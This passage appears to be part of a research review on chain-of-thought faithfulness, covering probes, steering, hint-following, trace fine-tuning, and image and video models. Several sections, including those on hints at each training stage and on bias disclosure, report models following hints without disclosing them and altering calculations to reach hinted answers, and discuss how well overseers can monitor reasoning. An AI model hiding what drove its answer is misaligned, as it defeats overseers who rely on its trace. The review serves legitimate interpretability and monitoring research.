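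The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly favoured the wrong option. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching off the steering before the answer. In the confabulated traces, the false premise may itself have led the model to the wrong answer. The experiment shows that steering along a direction found before the reasoning can change both the reasoning and the answer, but not that an early answer normally determines the final answer independently of the trace.

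GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, behaved differently from the others. Its answers were much harder to predict before the trace on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. RL may have made the model rely more on what it writes, but Cox and colleagues caution that their steering method may not work on reasoning models.

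### Better pretraining, more unwritten reasoning

Models' ability to answer without written reasoning changes as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models whose base versions had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better after pretraining, were also better at reasoning without writing it out. Some architecture changes also improved this ability, while RL and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well an overseer can monitor a model through its reasoning, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

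draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post that collects further evidence, reaches the same conclusion. The post also mentions looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Looping lets a network do more sequential work per token, and so loosens the limit that makes written steps necessary in the first place.

Fine-tuning on the same traces may therefore affect different base models differently. A stronger model may be able to answer directly a problem that a weaker model can solve only by writing out the steps, in which case training is less likely to teach the stronger model to use the trace. However, the OpenAI result concerns what models can do without a trace, and a model that could answer directly may still follow its reasoning when it has some.

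An earlier comparison by Boppana and colleagues fits this trend only loosely. They trained probes on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on distilled models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Early in the trace, the probes predicted the final answer to MMLU questions best for R1 and worst for the smallest model. But results were similar for the three larger distilled models, and R1 differs from all the distilled models in training as well as size. Distilled models tend to be poor at answering without reasoning first, which could account for much of the gap between them and R1.

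### Recall and judgement

Questions that call for recall or judgement often need no intermediate results. If a model hasn't learned what a historical term means, writing a paragraph about each answer option won't supply the meaning. Multi-step calculation is different because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing a probe with a monitor that read only the text. If both become more accurate at the same rate, the trace reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it. If the probe is accurate from the start and only the monitor improves, they call the trace performative. Their score is the average difference between the two rates of improvement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was less performative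 on the harder questions, but some of the gap between probe and monitor remained.

In one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability barely changed. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's probability started at 90% or higher and never dropped below 90%.

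Signs of second thoughts, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, appeared 0.020 times per step in these confident traces, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty, but this is modest support, since apparent reconsiderations were still about half as common in the confident traces. The researchers also found no consistent link in time between reconsiderations and shifts in the probe's reading. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were more common shortly after a shift, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the text seemed to change first.

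The division between recall and calculation also has exceptions. *Drop the Act* (2026), which uses RL to reduce performative reasoning, found very low baseline scores on both school mathematics (0.006) and a version of MMLU (0.016), but higher scores on programming problems (0.267) and tool use (0.527). Boppana and colleagues used a different score, so the numbers aren't comparable. Still, if recall were the main cause of performative reasoning, the MMLU questions should have scored much higher than the programming problems. Perhaps the right tool is often obvious from the request. If so, whether the model can already answer would matter more than the type of task.

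### A hint or a bias fixes the answer

A hint can settle the answer before the model starts to reason. The trace then only has to reach that answer, and it may not mention the hint. A built-in bias can also settle the answer in advance. Cox and colleagues cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues that gave models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models tended towards yes or no on these pairs, then wrote reasoning to justify each answer.

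A trace that omits a hint the model was given is not necessarily a post-hoc rationale. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, traces that never mentioned a professor's hint still led the model to the hinted answer after the researchers removed the hint.

Whether the trace shows that a model used a hint depends heavily on what the model has to do with the hint. If the prompt says that the answer is B, the model can copy the letter without writing anything about it. If the prompt instead gives the answer as the remainder when 7 × 13 × 29 is divided by 4, a model that can't do this in one step has to write out the calculation to use the hint, and anyone reading the trace will see it. This is the necessity effect, which Emmons and colleagues first reported for Google's Gemini models.

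Dhoot repeated the experiment in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, and the effect held across 11 models from six families. Models followed simple hints without disclosing them at well above the baseline rate, but followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate.

*cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports three other findings that make the effect less reassuring for monitoring. The hints that required written reasoning varied by model as well as by task, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. How often a model followed hints also didn't predict how often it hid its use of them. And the post reports that models often wrote out reasoning they didn't need, probably because of how developers had trained them. Training that rewards or penalizes the trace itself could remove that habit. Models that got better at reasoning without writing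 would also need written reasoning for fewer hints.

### Hints at each stage of training

In a second forum post, Dhoot tested how training changes the use of simple hints. He compared four public versions of OLMo-3, taken after pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones), and RL with checkable answers. He chose 100 MMLU-Pro questions that the model could usually answer, added a hint to each prompt as metadata containing a wrong answer, and sampled 20 responses per question from each version. Another model judged whether each trace hid the hint's influence.

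The pretrained model followed the wrong hint about one time in ten. It had the highest rate of concealment, but mostly because it wrote long, repetitive text that never mentioned the metadata. In 9% of the concealing responses it gave the answer before the reasoning, and in another 6% it gave no reasoning.

After SFT, the model followed the hint almost twice as often, but concealed it in only 43% of those cases, the lowest rate of any stage. About half the time, it worked out the correct answer, pointed out that the hint in the metadata disagreed, and then gave the hint's answer anyway.

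DPO raised concealment above 50% while slightly reducing how often the model followed the hint. The model now often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation led to the hinted option, or reinterpreted the question to make that option correct. RL reduced hint-following to its lowest level but left concealment about the same.

Dhoot also compared responses with and without reasoning. A chain of thought reduced unfaithful responses by 8 percentage points in the pretrained model, 11 after SFT and 13 after RL. After DPO it increased them by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Reasoning therefore usually helped the model resist the hint, which it couldn't have done if it only justified an answer already chosen.

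These results come from one researcher's study of one line of models. A repeat on 60 GPQA questions gave a similar but noisier pattern. The results count against the idea that SFT is the main source of hint concealment, since concealment rose at the preference stage. But the drop in concealment from pretraining to SFT may mostly reflect better formatting, and the post doesn't separate the effect of reasoning traces from that of the other SFT data.

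### The trace runs on past the decision

Even when a model needs its trace to find an answer, it may keep writing after it has found one. Training does little to discourage this. RL that rewards correct answers may not penalise extra steps, and trace fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the teacher's whole trace, including any checks and restatements after the solution.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured how the influence of steps changes along a chain. The researchers corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and recorded the model's margin M: its score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one, adjusted so that different models are comparable. They then calculated the percentage fall:

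$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, which means the corrupted trace made the model more confident in the correct answer.

In tests of Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B on school mathematics, bracket matching and deductions about invented categories, the most influential step came 70–85% of the way through the chain. The researchers concluded that later steps have little or even a negative effect.

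The detailed results are less uniform. In mathematics, scores peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8, and in bracket matching at step 9 of 12 for Gemma and step 11 for the other two models. In the deduction task, they peaked at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, so those models had no unused reasoning at the end. Any set of scores has a highest point, so a peak doesn't by itself show that the model made its decision there. Because the researchers cut the chain at the corrupted step, a low score can mean either that the model ignored the step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

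In its deductions, Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly, but its average score was −52.5, and the score fell from −22.9 to −120.2 after the peak. A trace with no effect on the answer should score close to zero, so Gemma's traces did affect its confidence, in the wrong direction, although the researchers call them post-hoc rationalisations.

A replacement test by Li and colleagues gives better evidence that models write steps they don't use. The test took a step written after the internal reading had stopped changing, replaced it with irrelevant text, and kept the rest of the trace in place. Accuracy didn't change.

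Boppana and colleagues estimated how much text this may involve by stopping R1's reasoning once the probe reached a chosen level of confidence and using the probe's answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. So long stretches of little-used reasoning at the end of a trace aren't limited to easy questions.

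The later steps in a trace can still matter in individual cases. On a question about Python 3, R1 reached about 90% confidence in an answer that fits the older Python 2. At step 38, the trace brought up the difference between the versions and corrected the answer, and the probe's reading changed with the text. Stopping at 80% confidence would have kept the wrong answer. The later steps may serve as a check that usually changes nothing but occasionally catches a mistake.

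### The training rationales fit a known answer

When a person or a teacher model writes a rationale from a known answer, the reasoning in the training data is post hoc. A student model trained on that data doesn't have to choose its answer first, too. If the rationale contains a real calculation, the student can learn to do the calculation and take its answer from the result.

Rationales that state the answer in the first sentence pose a greater risk. Suppose a training example begins, "This is rude because it embarrasses the guest." To predict the word "rude", the student model has to classify the action before it has generated any reasons. Training on many such examples would move the decision to the start of the trace. An intervention test could miss this, because changing "rude" to "polite" might well change the final answer even though the reasons after the first sentence did not affect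 the decision.

Many of the rationales that the *SCOTT* researchers read did not support their answers. When a rationale doesn't support the answer, it does little to help a student model reach it, so the model is more likely to learn to go directly from question to answer.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. To test them properly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions and final answers, one with rationales written before the teacher knew the answer and one with rationales written afterwards. They could then probe each copy for its answer before it starts to reason, and corrupt the reasons while leaving any early statement of the answer intact.

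### Strength of the evidence

| Condition | Evidence that the answer comes first | Evidence that the trace then has no effect | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can answer directly | Strong for small instruction-tuned models | Moderate | Misleading traces can reverse the answer |
| The task needs recall or judgement | Moderate | Limited | Studies disagree about which tasks are most affected |
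| A hint or bias fixes the answer | Moderate for simple hints | Weak | Some hints act through the trace, and complex ones require written calculation |
| The trace runs on past the decision | Moderate | Moderate for individual steps | Late corrections |
| Training rationales fit a known answer | Weak | Weak | Rationales that contain the real calculation |

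## Does training on traces work for questions about images?

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on traces usually makes it better at reasoning about images. But it rarely makes the model much more accurate than training on answers alone, and sometimes makes it less accurate. The model's traces match the image more closely and agree with its answer more often. It is much less clear whether the answer depends on the traces, because most researchers who have edited the traces of image models used models trained with RL.

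Many questions about images ask what is present or where it is, and a model may be able to answer them without intermediate steps. In those cases, writing out steps adds little and gives the model more chances to misdescribe the image.

### Traces compared with answers alone

Two well-known attempts date from 2024. LLaVA-CoT is a model trained on traces divided into a summary, a caption, the reasoning and a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on traces, then used DPO to favour better traces. However, *SFT or RL?* (2025) concluded that imitated reasoning often doesn't help vision-language models.

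In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both 2024 methods on six newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used three datasets: ChartQA (questions about charts), CLEVR (questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes) and CV-Bench (questions about objects, depth and position). The LLaVA-CoT method did worse than ordinary trace fine-tuning in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the Zhang method did worse in 16.

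For the ordinary method, GPT-5 mini used the image, question and correct answer to write traces of three to eight steps. On ChartQA, training on these traces made all six models 3 to 11 points more accurate when they reasoned. On CLEVR, the three smaller models improved and the three larger ones got worse.

Sinha and colleagues also trained the models on answers alone and had them answer directly. These models beat the trace-trained ones in all twelve comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.3 points on ChartQA and 0.3 to 8.9 points on CLEVR, with an average lead of about 3 points on each. The improvement over the untrained models therefore came from practice on the task, and the traces made that improvement smaller.

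### Judging whether an image is persuasive

Training on traces works slightly better when the question calls for judgement. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models an AI-generated image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and asked whether the image conveyed the message persuasively. They kept only images on which most human raters agreed, which left about 823 for training and 206 for testing.

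For each training image, a larger model from the same family received the correct label and wrote up to seven short rationales. The rationales differed in whether they included evidence against the label as well as for it, and in whether they discussed the whole scene or particular details.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images, so guessing scores 50%.

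| Model | Untrained, direct | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained on answers, direct | Trained on answers, with reasoning | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 61.9% | 74.6% | 69.1% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2% | 56.9% | 73.7% | 64.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 72.1% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 72.9% | 65.8% | 72.5% |

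Training on traces beat answer-only training by an average of 1.2 points. The gains for Phi and Gemma were barely statistically significant (p = 0.038 and 0.042). The trace-trained models also had about 5,700 training examples, compared with 823 for the answer-only models, because each image came with several rationales. In a check with photographs from the web, the advantage of training on traces was 1.9 points for Qwen and 0.7 for Phi.

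The clearer benefit of training on traces is that the model can explain its answer without losing accuracy. Models fine-tuned only on answers lost 5.5 to 9.4 points of accuracy when asked to reason first, and LLaVA left out the requested rationale 86% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also did worse than answer-only fine-tuning on all four models.

Lee and colleagues suggest that training on traces helps by discouraging a shortcut. Untrained models often treated any object related to the message, such as a coffee machine, as proof that the image was persuasive. The share of Phi's "yes" answers that used this reasoning fell from 65% to 26% after training on traces. The share also fell for Qwen and LLaVA, but rose from 1.8% to 4.4% for Gemma. Avoiding this shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's accuracy improved the most when trained on traces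 rather than answers alone.

Correcting the training rationales didn't reliably help either. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite rationales that contained unsupported claims or faulty reasoning. In smaller training runs, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Phi and 0.5 for Gemma, but fell by 1.3 for Qwen and 1.6 for LLaVA. Some of the rewritten rationales gave more space to details that favoured the opposite label, which may have made them less useful for training.

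### Truer descriptions and better agreement

Lee and colleagues then compared three properties of the rationales across untrained models, models trained on traces and models trained with an answer-only reward. The last is a form of RL in which the model writes a rationale but training acts only on its one-word answer. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Property | Untrained | Answer-only reward | Trained on traces |
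|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness: the image supports the rationale | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Consistency: the rationale supports the answer | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity: weakening the cited evidence makes the answer less likely | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

GPT-6 Astra judged whether the rationales were grounded. In a check of 300 rationales, it disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 42, and in 33 of those it rejected a rationale that the majority had accepted. The true groundedness figures may therefore be somewhat higher.

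Traces improved groundedness most for Gemma (from 52% to 80%) and LLaVA (from 58% to 81%). For Qwen, the answer-only reward did better than traces (87% compared with 82%). The teachers' rationales were only 80–86% grounded, which probably limited what the students could learn from them.

A reward for correct answers doesn't discourage false descriptions. One model trained this way described a first-aid box as a gift box and still correctly judged the image unpersuasive. Of 31 ungrounded rationales in that test, 27 came with a correct answer.

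The near-perfect consistency of the trace-trained models is unsurprising, since almost every rationale in their training data supported its label. A model that chose its answer first and wrote a rationale to match would also score close to 100%, so the score doesn't show that the answer depends on the rationale.

Whether a rationale was good also had little to do with whether the answer was right. Trace-trained models gave rationales that were both grounded and consistent for 72–83% of their correct answers, depending on the model, and for 74–81% of their wrong ones. Someone checking the rationale against the image would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

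### Testing sensitivity by editing the image

To measure sensitivity, Lee and colleagues changed the evidence that a rationale cited:

1. GPT-5 turned the rationale into an instruction for weakening the visual evidence behind the model's answer.
2. An image-editing model carried out the instruction.
3. The original model judged the edited image, and the researchers compared the probability of its first answer before and after the edit.

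For an image I, an edited image I′, a message m and the model's first answer ŷ, they calculated

$$\Delta = \log P(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid I', m).$$

The rationale passes if Δ is above zero, so even a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough. But requiring a change of more than 0.1 nats lowered the scores by at most 3.5 points.

In one example, the message was "Use an exercise ball to balance your body". The trace-trained model cited a colourful, anatomically detailed figure sitting on the ball. When the editor replaced the figure with an ordinary person and kept the ball, the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no".

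Training on traces lowered sensitivity in three of the four models and raised it in Gemma, from 63.4% to 69.3%. The largest drop was in LLaVA, from 79.5% to 57.2%. Lee and colleagues think that when teachers were asked for many visual details, they included some unimportant ones, and that the students learned to cite those too.

The average fall from 75.1% to 65.7% probably exaggerates the change. Any small drop in probability counts as a pass, so even irrelevant edits passed 54% of the time in untrained models and 47% in trace-trained ones. Edits to the cited evidence passed more often than irrelevant edits, by about 21 points before training and 19 after. These two averages are close partly because Gemma's large rise offsets falls in the other three models.

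Editing the image doesn't directly test whether the answer depends on the trace, because the edit can affect the answer either through the trace or directly. The model may have used the colourful figure to reach its answer even if the sentence about it had no effect. To test dependence on the trace, researchers would have to keep the original image and edit the trace. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't establish causal reliance on the trace.

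The test is also limited by the quality of the edits. Human raters judged that the edits had changed persuasiveness in the intended direction for 75% of the edited images.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Asking an untrained model to reason can make it worse at answering questions about images. Sinha and colleagues found a loss in all six of their comparisons:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | With reasoning | Change (points) | InternVL3.5-4B, direct | With reasoning | Change (points) |
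|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.44% | 79.23% | −4.21 | 86.25% | 82.33% | −3.92 |
| CLEVR | 86.25% | 85.71% | −0.54 | 65.50% | 65.17% | −0.33 |
| CV-Bench | 70.75% | 66.96% | −3.79 | 61.82% | 59.82% | −2.00 |

They wanted to know whether the models had settled on an answer before they reasoned. After each part of a trace, they added the words "Therefore the answer is" and recorded ℓ<sub>t</sub>, the average probability of the tokens in the correct answer. Their measure of early commitment is

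$$\text{EC-AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\log \ell_t(\text{answer}) - \log \ell_t(\text{padding})\right),$$

where T is the length of the trace and "padding" is a meaningless token that serves as a baseline. Suppose a question asks for the sum of two bars in a chart, 30 and 12. The score is high if the model already gives 42 a high probability before reading either bar, and lower if the probability rises only after the trace has recorded both values.

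On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.94 and InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.24. The larger model scored lower than the smaller one in all three model families and on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues conclude that smaller models often choose an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it.

The score doesn't establish that, because it tracks the probability of the correct answer, which may be high when the model can get the answer from the image without reasoning. The effect of size is also surprising, because Lanham and colleagues found that larger text models relied less on written reasoning. The prompt's instruction to think step by step may be partly responsible, since Li, Qiu and Xu showed that such an instruction can hide an answer that a vision-language model already has. The added words "Therefore the answer is" should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

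A second measure, visual dependence, compares the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when given the real image and when given a blank one, with the same partial trace. After training on traces, the score fell in 15 of 18 comparisons. For InternVL3.5-8B on CLEVR, it fell from 0.59 to −0.03, so the image no longer helped the model predict the answer.

Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that trace fine-tuning makes models rely more on what the text alone suggests. But the text includes the trace, so once the trace contains the values 30 and 12, a model that uses its reasoning can answer 42 without going back to the chart. A lower score could therefore mean that the answer depends more on the trace, which is what trace fine-tuning should achieve. Changing the values in the trace but not in the chart would show which explanation is right.

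### Attention-guided fine-tuning

Sinha and colleagues tried to improve trace fine-tuning by adding two terms to the standard loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{ans}}}\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log A_t.$$

The first added term discourages the model from committing to an answer early. π<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the next token at position t of the trace is the first token of the answer, and π<sub>ans</sub> is the same probability at the point where the answer should begin. If the two are equal, that position contributes 0.69 to the average. If π<sub>t</sub> is a tenth of π<sub>ans</sub>, it contributes about 0.10. In practice, the researchers applied this term only to the first half of the trace.

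The second added term encourages the model to keep attending to the image while it writes its reasoning. A<sub>t</sub> is the share of the model's attention that goes to visual tokens, averaged over its layers. A share of 0.1 contributes 2.3 to the loss, while a share of 0.5 contributes only 0.69.

Compared with standard trace fine-tuning, the new loss improved accuracy in 17 of 18 cases, by an average of 1.0 point on ChartQA, 3.8 on CLEVR and 2.6 on CV-Bench. The next table shows answer-only training's remaining lead, in points, with negative numbers where the trace-trained model was better.

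| Model | ChartQA, standard loss | ChartQA, new loss | CLEVR, standard loss | CLEVR, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.32 | 2.14 | 1.45 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.85 | 3.05 | 8.86 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.64 | 1.04 | 5.59 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.05 | 2.15 | 0.75 | −1.22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.78 | 2.66 | 0.33 | −1.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.63 | 0.32 | 3.58 | −1.64 |

On CLEVR, whose questions often combine several comparisons, training on traces worked worse than training on answers alone for five of the six models, but slightly better once the new loss was used. On ChartQA, training on answers alone still worked better for every model, even with the new loss.

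With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, the term that discourages early commitment added 0.5 points on its own, the term that encourages attention to the image added 1.4, and the two together added 2.3. Early-commitment scores also fell and attention to the image rose, but the loss directly rewards such changes, so they are weak evidence of better reasoning.

In a more independent test, the researchers took 500 questions that all the models answered correctly and covered the part of the image with the relevant information. On CLEVR, this lowered confidence in the correct answer by 60 points for models trained with the new loss and by 28 points for those given standard trace fine-tuning. On ChartQA, the drops were 44 and 16 points, respectively. The new loss therefore makes answers depend more on the relevant part of the image, but the models may still use that information directly from the image rather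 than through the trace.

### Wrong image crops and wrong sentences

Some models trained with RL can zoom in on an image while they reason. The model chooses a rectangle, a tool crops the image to it, and the crop becomes part of the trace. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small details in high-resolution images.

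The researchers edited the traces in two ways. In one test, they used GPT-4o to add mistakes to the written steps and kept the crops the same. In the other, they replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the image and left the text unchanged. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test set | DeepEyes, wrong text | DeepEyes, wrong crops | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops |
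|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 | −3.16 | −0.55 |

Every drop caused by wrong text was statistically significant, but none of the changes caused by wrong crops were. These models' answers therefore depend partly on their written reasoning, but hardly at all on the crops when the text is present.

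The crops may still have affected the answer through text the model wrote earlier. Suppose a crop shows a sign that reads "Exit 7", and the model writes this down. If an experimenter then swaps the crop but keeps the sentence, the model can still get the answer from the text. Swapping the crop and having the model rewrite the steps after it would capture this indirect effect.

Many crops also didn't show enough to answer the question. GPT-4o could answer from DeepEyes's crops alone in 59% of cases on V* Bench and 26% on HR-Bench 8K. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the usual rewards, which encourage a model to zoom in whether or not the crop contains anything useful.

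They therefore added a reward for crops from which another model could answer the question correctly. They multiplied this reward by a factor that favoured small crops, because without that factor the model learned to select very large areas or the whole image. After this training, wrong crops lowered accuracy on V* Bench by 3.66 points, a significant effect, but the average effects on the two HR-Bench sets were still not significant. Wrong text now lowered accuracy by 17 to 18 points on all three sets, so the model also depended more on its written steps.

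### Misleading reasoning and captions

An RL-trained image model can do well without its reasoning but still give a wrong answer because of it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including VLAA-Thinker from the *SFT or RL?* study. They used five sets of questions about counting, position and other spatial relations.

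First, they replaced the reasoning with a short, uninformative thought. Accuracy rose in 12 of 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 points, so the models rarely needed their traces on these tasks.

The researchers then started each trace with a statement favouring a randomly chosen wrong option and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct option dropped close to zero. Adding "But I think" after the false statement reversed much of the drop. Small text models behaved much the same way in the tests by Cox and colleagues.

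Misleading captions also lowered accuracy. But a caption is part of the prompt, so this result shows that the models relied on text over the image, not that their answers depended on their reasoning.

Some models, such as SpaceR, resisted the misleading reasoning better, often by giving the right answer after a trace that supported the wrong one. SpaceR's initial confidence in the correct answer predicted very well which questions it would still get right (0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while for VLAA-Thinker the figure was only 0.611. High accuracy after a misleading trace can therefore mean that a model ignores its reasoning. A model that used its trace would have to correct the mistake before answering to reach the same accuracy.

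Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using RL with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy generally rose during training, while the share of answers that agreed with the trace fell. Adding captions and reasoning, both true and false, to the training data made the model much better at handling false captions, but helped less with false reasoning.

Rewarding the model when its trace and answer agreed restored consistency. But when this reward was combined with the added captions and reasoning, the model learned to follow whatever helpful hints it received instead of judging whether they were true. Results also varied greatly between repeated runs, sometimes more than between training sets.

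Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and contradicted their traces less often. But the researchers couldn't insert text directly into these models' reasoning, so they asked the models to begin with the false statement, which may influence them less.

### Disclosure of biases

When models answer questions about images, their traces often leave out what influenced the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. They added cues to the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside one option, or to the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Each question had two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to the wrong answer. When a model followed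 the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 checked whether the trace acknowledged the cue's influence.

LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, the two reasoning models that the researchers classed as SFT-trained, almost never acknowledged the cue and did no better than ordinary instruction-tuned models. RL-trained models, including QVQ, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, acknowledged it much more often.

This is weak evidence about the training method. VLM-R1's makers call it "R1-style", which usually implies RL, so LLaVA-CoT may be the only clear case of trace fine-tuning. The RL group also includes commercial models that differ from LLaVA-CoT in many other ways. The researchers saw only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning.

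The kind of cue also mattered. Even RL-trained models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models disclose a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. Results on two other image sets fit this idea. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, they often said they used the background. When they judged whether a celebrity had blond hair, none said they used the person's gender, although it affected their answers and many traces mentioned it.

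In some traces, the model reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the one the cue favoured. In one, it wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could warn a reader about an influence the trace doesn't mention. They appeared less often with visual cues, which makes the influence of those cues even harder to detect.

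## Does training on traces work for questions about videos?

Fine-tuning on traces makes some video models more accurate and others less accurate. In two studies, a 7-billion-parameter model did worse on most benchmarks after trace fine-tuning than before. In three others, trace fine-tuning mostly beat answer-only fine-tuning, in one case by 6.2 points on the same questions. The gains were clearest with traces that refer to particular frames or moments, and on questions about actions and movement. None of these five studies edited a trace to see whether the answer would change, so they provide much more evidence about accuracy than about whether the models' answers depend on their traces.

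### Traces that lowered accuracy

Both studies that found losses used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned it on the trace data of Video-R1, an earlier model whose developers hoped reasoning skills would carry over from images to video. According to *VersaVid-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they used SFT on 165,000 examples, then RL on about 260,000, more than half of them images.

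Liu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three benchmarks. Video-MME has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, MVBench has 20 tasks that require more than one frame, and VideoMMMU has questions that often need several steps of reasoning.

| Training | Video-MME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |
| SFT on Video-R1 traces | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
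| RL | 66.1% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| SFT on Video-R1 traces, then RL | 61.7% | 64.3% | 53.5% |

RL alone raised the MVBench score by 4 points, but RL after trace fine-tuning recovered little of the loss. Liu and colleagues blame low-quality traces, which they think distorted a strong model and gave RL a poor starting point. They didn't measure the quality of the traces or try better ones. A model they trained on answers alone scored 67.0% on Video-MME, but it learned from a different mixture of text, images and videos.

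Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of fine-tuning on a wider range of questions. The questions in NExT-QA and IntentQA are about causes, the order of events and people's intentions. In MixVidQA, which Chen and colleagues built, short segments of two videos alternate, and each question is about only one of the videos.

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained on answers | Trained on traces |
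|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 50.3 | 45.7 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| LongVideoBench | 41.8 | 36.0 | 49.4 | 43.7 |
| MVBench | 61.1 | 57.7 | 61.7 | 57.1 |
| NExT-QA | 75.7 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| IntentQA | 87.9 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 82.1 |
| MixVidQA | 24.0 | 16.0 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

Answer-only training scored 3 to 11 points higher than trace fine-tuning on all six. RL after trace fine-tuning also did worse than RL alone on all six. Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces forced the model to imitate reasoning beyond its ability.

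Their comparison isn't a fair test of that idea, because the two models learned from different examples. The researchers trained the answer-only model on 10,800 examples they had selected for RL, with three passes through the set. They trained the trace model on 18,309 examples they had rejected for RL because the untrained model's five attempts at each were too similar. For questions, this meant that all five were right or all five were wrong. More than half of the 18,309 examples asked for a caption instead of an answer.

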